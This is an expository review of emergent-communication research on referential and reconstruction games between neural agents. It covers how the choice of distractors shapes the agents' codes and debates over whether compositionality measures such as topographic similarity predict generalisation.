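Lazaridou and colleagues used images with these same eight colours and five shapes. They simulated a receiver with perfect information about the target's colour or shape, and its scores were within about a point of those in the table's random rows. A full description scores only five points higher than a colour word when there is one random distractor, but more than twice as high when there are nineteen.

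### Objects as lists of attributes

In the first set of experiments, each object was one of 463 everyday concepts, described by 573 yes-or-no attributes such as "has a tail" or "has wheels". The agents trained on 363 concepts and were tested on the other 100. The receiver chose among five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Both agents learned with REINFORCE and had 100 symbols available.

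| Maximum message length | Distinct messages | Success on training concepts | Success on new concepts | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 0.26 |

Topographic similarity is the correlation between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their messages are. It was low but above chance at every message length. In the code with the longest messages, the messages for 32% of mammals began with the same two symbols, and those for 36% of vehicles began with a different pair. Some of this structure probably comes from the networks themselves, since untrained agents also used somewhat similar messages for similar objects, although they won no more often than chance.

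The agents with the shortest messages had only 31 messages for 363 concepts, nearly 12 concepts per message, and still won 92% of rounds. Random distractors seldom expose this ambiguity. If the sender uses 31 messages equally often, the formula above gives a best possible score of about 94% with four distractors. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble leaving such a code because it already earns most of the reward. They compare it to partial pooling in Lewis's game. Allowing longer messages largely removed the ambiguity, much as spare signals helped Barrett's simulated players.

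The researchers then replaced the random distractors with concepts that often appear together in photo captions, so a goat was more likely to appear with a sheep or a cow than with a bike or an eggplant. Training took longer. Early on, the agents reached up to 40% success by settling on the right topic and guessing within it.

The new distractors also changed which concepts shared a message. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the similarity of the attribute lists of concepts with the same message, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With random distractors, the median similarity was 0.26 for messages of up to two symbols and 0.43 for messages of up to five. With distractors from the captions, it fell to 0.15 and 0.17.

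The choice of distractors provides some of the clearest evidence that the task shapes the code. When sheep and goats rarely appear together as candidates, the agents can use one message for both with few errors, and that message looks a bit like a word for a category. If the two often appear together, the agents have to distinguish them, and sharing a message between unrelated things leads to fewer errors. The more realistic setting, where similar things often appear together, therefore made the ambiguous messages less like human category words.

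With the longest messages, the sender described 98% of the concepts not seen in training using messages it had never sent before, and the receiver still chose correctly 81.6% of the time. Success fell to 47% on invented objects that combined attributes at their usual frequencies, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels, and to 43% when all attributes were equally likely.

### The same agents with raw images

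In the second set of experiments, the agents saw computer-generated images of a single coloured object on a coloured floor. Their image networks had no earlier training, so the agents could learn what mattered in an image only from the game. Lazaridou and colleagues ran four versions of the game, labelled A to D.

| Game | Distractors | Object's location for sender and receiver | Distinct messages | Success on new images | Topographic similarity | What the messages described |
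|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | Same | 1,068 | 93.6% | 0.13 | Mainly location |
| B | 1 | Same | 13 | 93.4% | 0.006 | Nothing recognisable |
| C | 1 | Different | 8 | 85.7% | 0.07 | Mainly colour |
| D | 1 | Different | 5 | 89.9% | 0.06 | Colour |

Games A and B differ only in the number of distractors. The agents were equally successful in both, but the number of messages fell from 1,068 in game A to 13 in game B. In game A, the start of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. The researchers note that human players of similar games often describe location too. In game B, the messages had almost no relation to the object's attributes.

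Coarse location alone can't explain how often the agents won game A. A receiver that knew only which of nine areas of the image contained the target would win 69% of rounds. The agents must have either communicated location more precisely or added other information, plausibly about shape. Lazaridou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the sender's internal representation of the image. In game A, the classifiers recovered shape 90% of the time but colour only 25% of the time.

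Game C made location useless by moving the object in the receiver's image, and the agents' messages described colour instead. Game D had five colours and five shapes in equal numbers, so describing shape would have won as many rounds as describing colour. The agents still sent five messages, one for each colour, and won 90% of rounds, the rate that colour alone can achieve. The reward can't explain this preference. A more likely source is the image network, since the classifiers recovered colour from the sender's representation 82% of the time in this game and shape only 47% of the time.

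A code for both attributes would have won 98.5% of rounds, but the agents did not reach that rate. The distractors thus determine how much reward a simple code can get, while the network's tendencies and the difficulty of learning influence which simple code the agents find. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the codes "essentially overfit to the particular game situation". They also report that training was unstable and that some runs never converged.

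### What an optimal code must look like

These experiments show which codes particular agents settled on. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion and colleagues instead ask what the best possible code must look like. They call a code semantically consistent if two images with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random images, measured by the Euclidean distance between the lists of numbers that represent them. They then compare reconstruction and discrimination games.

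In their reconstruction game, the loss is the squared distance between the target and the receiver's version of it. For a given sender, the receiver's best response to a message $m$ is the average of all the images that get that message. Putting this response into the loss leaves the sender with the following quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X \mid m]$$

Optimal codes in the reconstruction game minimise the average spread of the images that share a message. K-means clustering minimises the same quantity when it sorts data points into groups around their averages. If the sender has any semantically consistent code available, the code with the smallest spread must be consistent too, so every optimal code in this game is semantically consistent.

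In the discrimination game, the receiver's best response is to rule out every candidate that would have got a different message and divide its probability equally among the rest. With one distractor, the sender then has to minimise

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

This expression depends on how often the sender uses each message, not on which images it is used for. Any sender that uses all its messages equally often is optimal, even if it assigns them to images at random. With more distractors, the expression is longer but has the same property.

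Suppose the sender has two messages for four equally common images, each represented by a single number (0, 1, 10 or 11). One code groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. Another groups 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. In the discrimination game with one random distractor, both codes win 75% of rounds, because the distractor gets the target's message half the time and the receiver then has to guess. In the reconstruction game, the average squared error is 0.25 for the first code and 25.25 for the second. The second figure equals the variance of all four images, so the second code's messages don't improve the receiver's estimate.

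Semantic consistency concerns images with the *same* message. Ben Zion and colleagues also define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, for images with *similar* messages. They prove that reconstruction produces spatial meaningfulness if the receiver responds to similar messages with similar images and its error never exceeds a quarter of the average error of always giving the best fixed answer.

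Let σ be the standard deviation of the images. The second condition puts each reconstructed image within 0.5σ of its target, and the first puts the reconstructions from two similar messages within about 0.21σ of each other. The two targets are therefore at most about 1.21σ apart, whereas two random images are √2σ, or about 1.41σ, apart in root-mean-square distance. For the discrimination game, Ben Zion and colleagues construct a case that meets the same conditions but lacks the property. Neither result guarantees that similar images get similar messages, because two messages with the same meaning can look quite different, as two captions of one photograph often do.

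The theorems describe which codes the reward permits, but training may not find them. To check, Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on images of coloured shapes, using Gumbel-softmax and 40 distractors. In both games, images with the same message were closer together than under a random assignment, by 48% with reconstruction and 18% with discrimination. The discrimination code was therefore consistent in practice, but less so than the reconstruction code. Topographic similarity was 0.34 with reconstruction and 0.09 with discrimination, even though the discrimination agents were far better at picking the target out of 41 candidates (62% against 32%). The discrimination agents also used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, although the theory predicts that discrimination should favour using as many as possible.

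*Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) reports a related experiment in which new receivers learned each game from the finished codes, without a sender. They did better with the code from the reconstruction game. This suggests that reconstruction codes carry more information, as one would expect when the receiver has no candidates to choose from.

The proofs about semantic consistency assume that the receiver can compute any function, while those about spatial meaningfulness instead assume the two conditions on the receiver. Both sets of proofs use the distance between images to measure how similar their meanings are, which is doubtful for raw pixels. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that the distractors are random.

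### Distractors that resemble the target

Ben Zion and colleagues extend the analysis to distractors chosen by label. If the distractor always has a different label from the target, so that a dog never appears with another dog, the sender does best by using its messages evenly and keeping each message to a single label. If the distractor always has the same label, the sender needs different messages for different dogs, and the best codes carry little information about whether the picture shows a dog.

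Levy and colleagues varied the distractors in this way for the agents whose messages they translated into English. Each target appeared with nine other photographs, chosen by the same rule in training and testing. For a giraffe, distractors from the same broad group might include a cow, and distractors from the same category were other photographs with giraffes.

| Distractors | Success | Share of vocabulary used | Overlap of translations with human captions (BLEU) |
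|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 68% | 6.9 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 66% | 9.2 |
| Same broad group | 77.4% | 73% | 6.1 |
| Same category | 70.5% | 56% | 7.4 |

The agents that had to tell giraffes from giraffes used the smallest share of their vocabulary, even though one might expect similar distractors to produce a richer language because there is more to describe. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size, though they didn't test this. The vocabulary gap between the last two rows is under two standard errors, so it is less certain than it looks. The translation result is firmer. Messages were easiest to translate when the distractors came from other categories, where Ben Zion and colleagues' analysis suggests that agents would use category words.

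Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, made low-level shortcuts harder to use. Their images showed several characters, such as letters, in different places. The target kept all the spatial relations in the sender's picture, and each of the two distractors changed at least one. A person would probably say something like "the A is left of the B". The agents won about 90% of rounds, but classifiers trained to identify the characters from the messages failed. The messages may have contained that information in a form the classifiers couldn't detect. Either way, hard distractors don't guarantee a description that people would recognise.

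### Describing a set instead of one object

Another option is to change the target. In 2021 Mu and Goodman argued that a game about a single object in a shared view encourages codes that are useless outside that game. They had the sender describe a set of objects with something in common, such as all the red ones, and in some versions the sender and receiver saw different examples. They report that the codes became much more systematic and interpretable on several measures, including how closely messages matched the underlying concepts. Consistent with this, Boldt and Mortensen counted far fewer synonyms in a concept game than in a game with single images.

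*Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025) built on this game to test whether such codes carry over to broader or narrower concepts. In each round, the receiver had to sort twenty objects, ten that shared a concept and ten distractors. The concepts ranged from generic ("circle") to specific ("small blue circle"). The distractors shared anywhere from none of the concept's attributes to all but one.

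Agents trained on the broader concepts sorted 82% to 96% of objects correctly when tested on the most specific concepts, depending on the number of attributes and values. Agents trained on the narrower concepts sorted 63% to 84% correctly when tested on the most generic ones. Random sorting would give 50%. The first group combined parts of earlier messages, while the second mostly reused whole messages.

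The distractors may explain why reuse worked. When no distractor shares an attribute with "small blue circle", the sender can mention only that the objects are circles, because that is enough to distinguish them from the distractors. Kobrock and colleagues argue that some messages can come to mean "circle" in this way before the agents have to describe circles in general.

### Testing a code on a harder game

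A code that contains only the distinctions its training rewarded should fail when the test requires finer ones. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) measured how badly such codes fail. They trained agents with 31 distractors, a vocabulary of ten symbols and messages of up to four symbols. They then tested the agents, normally with 99 distractors, on rounds like those in training and on harder ones. Some agents learned with REINFORCE. Others used VQEL, in which the sender first develops a code by playing both roles itself and then continues with a separate receiver.

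| Images | What made the test harder | REINFORCE, usual test | REINFORCE, harder test | VQEL, usual test | VQEL, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Two digits instead of one | 86.9% | 25.7% | 90.1% | 42.0% |
| Coloured shapes | Two objects instead of one | 86.5% | 45.5% | 88.7% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | All candidates from one class | 85.8% | 30.9% | 89.7% | 42.7% |
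| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Candidates that look alike | 88.8% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 49.7% |

Success fell by about half in most cases and by more for the REINFORCE agents on digits and ImageNet. The first two rows mix the effect of the distractors with that of unfamiliar images, since the agents had never seen an image with two digits or two shapes. The last two rows are more informative about distractors, because the photographs were of the same kind as in training and only the choice of distractors was different. Agents that had mostly learned to tell dogs from cars couldn't reliably tell one dog from another.

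Four positions with ten symbols each allow 10,000 messages, far more than the number of candidates, so a lack of possible messages doesn't explain the drop. To see whether the sender could do better, Samiei and colleagues let VQEL senders adjust their messages during the test. Before sending anything, the sender tried messages on its own message-reading network, which it had used when it played both roles, and changed the part that writes messages until that network could pick out the target. The receiver stayed the same.

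With this step, and with message lengths selected for each method, success on the harder ImageNet test rose from 43.9% to 71.1%. The smallest gain was on coloured shapes, from 47.6% to 55.9%. The receiver could therefore use more detailed messages than the sender had been sending, at least on photographs.

However, the comparison favours the adjusted sender because it saw the candidates and the ordinary one did not. A second version adjusted to the test images in general, without seeing the candidates in each round. It still reached 69.4% on ImageNet but only 57.9% on the everyday scenes, where the first version reached 66.5%. The method can also take hundreds of training steps for a single message, and too many steps make the results worse because the messages begin to suit the sender's own reader instead of the receiver.

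### What these games leave out

The experimenter chooses the distractors in all of these games, whereas in conversation the alternatives come from the situation, and a speaker can often see them and choose words accordingly. The captions that Lazaridou and colleagues used are a rough substitute for such situations, since they record which things people mention together, not which things a listener might confuse. Changing the distractors can reduce the number of messages from 1,068 to 13 without lowering the score, so a high success rate in one game is weak evidence of how well the same code would work in another.

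Most of the games also end after one message. A person who hears "the red one" and sees two red objects can ask which one, and the speaker can then add a detail. As Samiei and colleagues note, other researchers have trained agents to ask for clarification, but this requires a receiver that can reply. In a one-turn game the receiver must guess, and the sender learns of the confusion only through a lower reward after the round.

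## Whether agents describe objects by their attributes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) uses a game called Task & Talk, which lets the receiver ask questions about objects that combine attributes such as colour and shape. The game directly tests whether the agents' language is compositional. Agents with one word for "red" and another for "triangle" can describe a red triangle even if they have never seen one, while agents with a separate name for every object cannot. Later researchers have disagreed about how often words for attributes emerge and how much agents gain from them.

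### A game of questions and answers

The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (dotted, filled, dashed or solid). One agent, the answerer, sees the object. The other, the questioner, sees only a task, which is an ordered pair of attributes such as (colour, shape). In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the object's values for the two attributes. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise, and both learn with REINFORCE. Because the questioner has no candidates to choose from, the game is closer to reconstruction than to discrimination.

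Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. A questioner that guessed at random would get both values right about 6% of the time. The researchers tried three combinations of vocabulary and memory, and the agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects with all three.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
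|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. Its two replies could form 4,096 combinations, so it gave each object one or more codes of its own. A red filled triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. The questioner used the code to identify the object and reported whichever attributes its task required. The agents usually failed on new objects because they had no agreed codes for them.

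Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and 12 answer symbols, one for each value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner's first symbol identified the task, with X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, in either order. Its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer then had to convey one of 16 pairs of values, which it did by dividing the pairs among combinations of its two replies, a strategy already known from game theory. The meaning of an answer symbol therefore depended on the task, the round and the other reply.

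Finally, the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. This time the questioner used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The reply 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, while 2 meant purple after X and square after Y. Given a red filled square and the task (shape, colour), the questioner sent Y and received 2 (square), then sent X and received 4 (red). The answerer made most of the remaining mistakes on new objects, such as giving the wrong colour when asked for the colour.

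These restrictions left the agents almost no other way to win. An answerer without memory has to give the same reply whenever it gets the same object and the same question. In a task about colour and shape, the two replies have to distinguish 16 pairs of values, and two replies of four symbols each allow exactly 16 combinations. None is left over to reflect the style, so both replies can depend only on colour and shape. With three question symbols, the questioner has to reuse one of the same questions, say X, when the task is about colour and style. By the same reasoning, the reply to X can then depend only on colour and style. The only attribute in both lists is colour, so X has to ask for the colour. (This assumes that the questions depend only on the task, as they did in the code that emerged.)

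The 74.4% accuracy is therefore evidence that agents can be forced into a compositional code, which is close to what Kottur and colleagues conclude. It is weaker evidence about which restriction mattered, because they changed the vocabulary and the memory together. The test was also small. The scores match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 held-out objects with six tasks each would give.

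### How to score a code

Kottur and colleagues could read their agents' codes, but that is impractical for hundreds of codes with thousands of messages each. In Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, the researchers instead scored each code with three measures. The established one is topographic similarity, which Lazaridou and colleagues had also used:

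$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d(x_i, x_j),\; e(m_i, m_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs of objects } i, j$$

Here $d$ is the number of attributes on which two objects differ. The distance $e$ between their messages is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, compares the ranking of object pairs by $d$ with their ranking by $e$. If a code has one symbol for the colour followed by one for the shape, a red triangle and a red circle differ in one attribute and one symbol. A red triangle and a blue circle differ in two of each. The two distances are equal for every pair, so the score is 1. A random code scores about 0.

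The score doesn't show how a code achieves this match. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which is high if each position in the message is about one attribute only:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

In this formula, $L$ is the message length and $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$. The mutual information $I(s_j; a)$ is the number of bits of information the symbol gives about attribute $a$. It is highest for attribute $a_1^j$ and second highest for $a_2^j$. The entropy $H(s_j)$ measures how much the symbol varies. Suppose there are four equally common colours and four equally common shapes. A position that always gives the colour provides 2 bits about colour and 0 about shape, and its entropy is 2 bits, so it scores (2 − 0)/2 = 1. A position with the same entropy that provides 1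 bit about each scores 0.

The third measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, uses the number of times each symbol occurs instead of the symbol in each position. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

The measures can give the same code very different scores. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote a miniature code that spells out the first attribute with two symbols and the second with one, always in the same positions. It scored 1 on positional disentanglement, 0.82 on topographic similarity and 0.42 on the bag-of-symbols measure. Another code used separate symbols for the two attributes but varied their order. It scored 0.43 on positional disentanglement, 0.75 on topographic similarity and 1 on the bag-of-symbols measure. A low score can therefore mean that a code is compositional in a way the measure doesn't cover.

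### Larger sets of objects

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that small sets of objects, such as Kottur and colleagues' 64, exaggerate the agents' failures. They used a reconstruction game with one message and no questions, and varied the number of objects from 25 to 10,000 by changing the number of attributes (two to four) and values per attribute (four to 100). They held out 10% of the combinations for testing and counted only runs with more than 99.9% training accuracy.

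Success on new combinations of attribute values rose with the number of objects (correlation 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each, the agents got none of the new combinations right, even when the researchers made the networks smaller to prevent memorisation. With two attributes of 100 values each, they got nearly all of them right without any restriction on memory. Having far more messages than objects did no harm, which contradicts the idea that agents generalise only when their vocabulary is limited.

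A larger world also provides more training examples, so the researchers ran a test with a fixed number of them. They drew 10,000 objects from each world, whatever its size, and used 90% for training.

| Values per attribute | Possible objects | Share of them drawn | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 51% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 25% | 22.8% |

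The agents did worse as each attribute value appeared in fewer combinations. An agent that has seen red with nearly every shape has good evidence that colour and shape vary independently, but one that has seen red with only a few shapes can learn those combinations as special cases.

How many attributes a message must cover also depends on the game. A reconstruction game requires all of them, but a game with candidates rarely does. Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, calculated the smallest number of attributes that singles out a target. With 63 random distractors and objects that had 20 attributes of four values each, this number was nearly always two or three. When Zhang selected only rounds that needed three, agents limited to two symbols fell about 50 percentage points short of the best agents, compared with about 25 points in rounds that needed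 two. So agents with longer messages used the extra symbols when the rounds required them.

### Generalisation without compositionality

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether the codes that generalise best are also the most compositional, which would be expected if agents handle new combinations by having a word for each value. Across 141 settings that varied in message length and in the numbers of attributes, values and symbols, they found a significant correlation for at least one of the three compositionality measures in only four.

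Four significant correlations is about what chance alone would produce from three independent tests per setting at the 1% level. But the tests could also have missed a real link, because the researchers usually ran each setting with ten seeds, and a correlation across ten runs has to reach almost 0.8 to be significant at that level. The individual codes are stronger evidence that a code can generalise well while scoring low on these measures. In one setting with 10,000 objects, the codes that succeeded on more than 98% of new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

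Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% succeeded on more than 80% of new combinations, compared with 50% of those that scored above 0.5 on the bag-of-symbols measure and 11% on topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that compositionality in the strict positional sense is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary.

The researchers analyzed one code from the 10,000-object setting in detail. Its messages had three symbols, although two would have been enough for two attributes of 100 values each. It scored 0.70 on positional disentanglement. The third symbol mostly encoded the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly encoded the second. When the researchers scrambled the other two positions, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute right 68% of the time from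 the second symbol alone. The code used only 98 and 96 different symbols in these positions, so some values had to share a symbol, and the first symbol resolved the ambiguity. When the receiver also had the first symbol, it got each attribute right 100% of the time. Similarly, the rest of an English sentence can settle what "bank" means.

Another code in the same setting also worked for more than 99% of new combinations, but its positional score was 0.05. When any one of its three symbols was scrambled, both attributes came out right in only 3% to 8% of cases. Chaabouni and colleagues could not work out its rule. The code can't simply have given each object its own arbitrary number, as the one from Kottur and colleagues' largest vocabulary did, because such a code would not work on new objects.

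### New learners

Chaabouni and colleagues found a clearer advantage for compositional codes when new learners had to learn them. They froze senders from runs that generalised well and trained a new receiver from scratch for each. These receivers were the same size as the original, a tenth of the size, or a simpler network that reads the whole message at once.

New receivers learned more compositional codes faster and did better with them on new combinations. Positional disentanglement had a correlation with learning speed of 0.87 for receivers like the original, 0.71 for the small ones and 0.35 for the simpler network. Its correlations with success on new combinations were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50. These correlations mostly disappeared when messages were 12 symbols long and the vocabulary had 50 symbols, so the advantage may depend on fairly short messages.

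*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes a large language-learning experiment, first done with people, that was repeated with neural networks. Like the people, the networks learned and generalised better from more structured languages. But this doesn't give two agents that only ever play each other a reason to develop such a language, because neither is rewarded for how easily a third agent could learn it. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that compositional codes might arise by chance and then spread because they are easier to pass on.

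### A code that mixes the attributes

Every game so far has rewarded the agents for reporting the same attributes that the researchers used to build the objects. In Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, the researchers ask what happens when the task needs something else. They wrote two codes by hand, both for objects with two attributes, $i_1$ and $i_2$, that take the same number of values $n$. The plain code sends the two values as they are. The entangled code sends their difference and their sum:

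$$m_1 = (i_1 - i_2) \bmod n, \qquad m_2 = (i_1 + i_2) \bmod n$$

The notation "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$, which is always between 0 and $n-1$. For example, with $n = 5$, the plain code sends the object (3, 1) as (3, 1), and the entangled code sends it as (3 − 1, 3 + 1) = (2, 4).

A receiver that gets only the 2 knows that the first value exceeds the second by 2, counting round from 4 to 0. That fits (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4), which include every possible value of both attributes, so the 2 alone reveals nothing about either one. The 4 alone fits (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4), and it also reveals nothing about either attribute. Only (3, 1) fits both symbols.

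A receiver can also calculate the answer. Adding the two symbols gives $2i_1$. Here 2 + 4 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the first value is 3, the only value from 0 to 4 whose double leaves that remainder. Subtracting the first symbol from the second gives $2i_2$ = 2, so the second value is 1. The rule works for every object, including those the receiver has never encountered.

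By the usual measures, however, the entangled code isn't compositional. Its positional disentanglement is 0, because no single symbol carries information about either attribute. In the five-value example, its topographic similarity is −0.5, lower than a random code's, because two objects that share an attribute always differ in both symbols, while objects that differ in both attributes sometimes share a symbol.

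Kharitonov and Baroni used 31 values per attribute, which gives 961 objects, and held out a fifth of them. They trained receivers on each code with three tasks. In the first, the receiver had to recover the two attributes. In the second, it had to output their difference and sum, which are the mixed values used in the entangled code. In the third, it had to output a different mixture that matched neither code. The table gives the results, averaged over 20 seeds, for a receiver built on an LSTM, a standard network for reading sequences.

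| Task for the receiver | Plain code, new objects | Entangled code, new objects | Plain code, epochs to learn | Entangled code, epochs to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the attributes | 0.97 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| Output the mixed values | 0.06 | 0.97 | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| Output another mixture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

The results reverse almost exactly when the task changes. In both successful cases the receiver only had to copy each symbol to its own output. In the other cases it had to do modular arithmetic, and it memorised the training objects without finding the rule. A second type of network showed the same reversal, with 0.97 against 0.10 when the task was to recover the attributes and 0.06 against 0.97 when the task used the mixed values.

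In another experiment, the objects were points in a disc, and the receiver had to recover each point's two coordinates. One code represented the coordinates directly. The other first rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so that each symbol depended on both coordinates. Receivers learned both codes about equally fast and equally well, because the last layer of a typical network can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy its input. How hard an entangled code is to read therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

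The sender in these experiments was a fixed formula, so the results show what receivers can do with a given code but not that two agents would develop the entangled code if the task rewarded it. They do give a plausible reason why the emergent codes of Chaabouni and colleagues could generalise with low scores while the entangled code scored 0.08 on recovering the attributes. Networks can probably read a code that two of them developed together, whereas Kharitonov and Baroni chose theirs to mix the attributes as thoroughly as possible.

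Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that a code is only better or worse for a particular task, but reply that the same basic factors recur across real-world tasks, which is why languages have a word for water and no single word for "water and the wind is blowing". An agent that must use one code for many tasks would then have a reason to name the factors separately. The games in this section mostly reward a single task, so they put little pressure on agents to do this.

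### Harder tests and looser measures

Auersperger and Pecina also question whether the earlier tests were difficult enough. In Chaabouni and colleagues' 10,000-object world, a held-out object combines two values that each appeared many times in training. Auersperger and Pecina instead made the value 0 rare. They included it in only three training objects, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and then tested the agents on the other 196 objects that contain it.

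They compared the standard networks with a modified design whose attention mechanism had already helped networks on tests of this kind. They trained each design 20 times.

| Networks | New combinations of common values | New combinations with the rare value | Positional disentanglement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Modified | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

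Runs that scored low on both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity never succeeded with the rare value. Some runs with high scores also failed, typically because the agents always replaced the rare value with the same wrong one. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

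Their evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of the code from the effect of the network, though. Standard receivers that learned from a perfectly compositional, handwritten code still got only 44% of the objects with the rare value right, while the modified ones got 100%. The standard agents' failure in the game could therefore come from the networks themselves, whatever code they developed. The researchers also calculated the compositionality scores from the messages about the rare value, so a sender that handled this value badly could do worse on both compositionality and accuracy.

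In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith dispute the usual measures of compositionality. They argue that emergent codes are compositional but irregular, as human languages are. English has synonyms such as "loves" and "adores", and words with several meanings such as "bank". "Went" expresses both an action and a tense, and Basque allows several word orders. These features all lower scores on the usual measures, even though both languages are compositional.

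Conklin and Smith trained agents to describe 15,625 simple sentences, each with one of 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. They measured four kinds of variation: synonyms, shared forms, free word order and the mixing of two parts of the meaning in one position. Each measure runs from 0 for a perfectly regular code to about 1 for a random one. Larger networks developed more irregular codes, with the average rising from 0.50 for the smallest networks to 0.69 for the largest, as Conklin (2025) reports in *Information Structure in Mappings*. Among the smallest networks, even the run with the freest word order tended to give the verb at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end. Positional disentanglement was only 0.24 in that run, yet the agents succeeded on 97.5% of ordinary new sentences and 73% of a harder set.

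Early in training, codes with less variation generalised better. This link faded later, which would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found little evidence of it when they compared finished codes. Conklin interprets this to mean that a code has to be regular enough for the task, and that further regularity has no benefit.

Conklin and Smith treat success on new sentences as the sign that a code is compositional. By that definition, no code could generalise without being compositional, so their results can't refute Chaabouni and colleagues, who use a stricter definition. The scores for variation are more useful evidence, since they show codes that are far from both random and regular. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* also argues that topographic similarity is to blame for the missing correlation between compositionality and generalisation. But Chaabouni and colleagues'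 other two measures showed no correlation either, and they have the same weakness that Conklin and Smith identify, since both expect each position or symbol to stand for a single attribute.

*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) compares emergent codes with fusion in human grammar, where one form expresses several attributes at once. The Spanish verb ending *-amos*, for example, expresses first person, plural and present tense, and none of its letters stands for any of the three. Fusion scores poorly on the usual measures, which favour one symbol per value. The agents had only eight characters, so most values needed several. The objects resembled verb forms, with 42 "roots" and a few grammatical attributes, such as one with two values and one with three. When the agents fused attributes, they most often fused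 the grammatical ones and left the root separate, as human languages tend to do. Their codes still had lower topographic similarity than the Spanish and Arabic verb forms used for comparison.

### Compositional codes by design

Researchers who want one symbol per value have usually had to arrange it. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, did so by choosing the message size. Their agents were two language models from different companies, with frozen weights. For each model, a separate program read the model's scored rounds and rewrote its instructions. The objects were strings of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and the messages were strings of 12 symbols from an alphabet of two, so there were 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages.

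Successful pairs gave each letter its own block of three symbols, so that *zjvx* became *ggm mgm gmm mmm*. On objects that had never come up in play, the code also worked better than a baseline without a code. In Chaabouni and colleagues' larger worlds, training succeeded only when there were, on average, at least 5.9 times as many available messages as objects. The tasks differ, however, because Anand and colleagues' receiver chose among eight candidates and so could often succeed with only part of the code.

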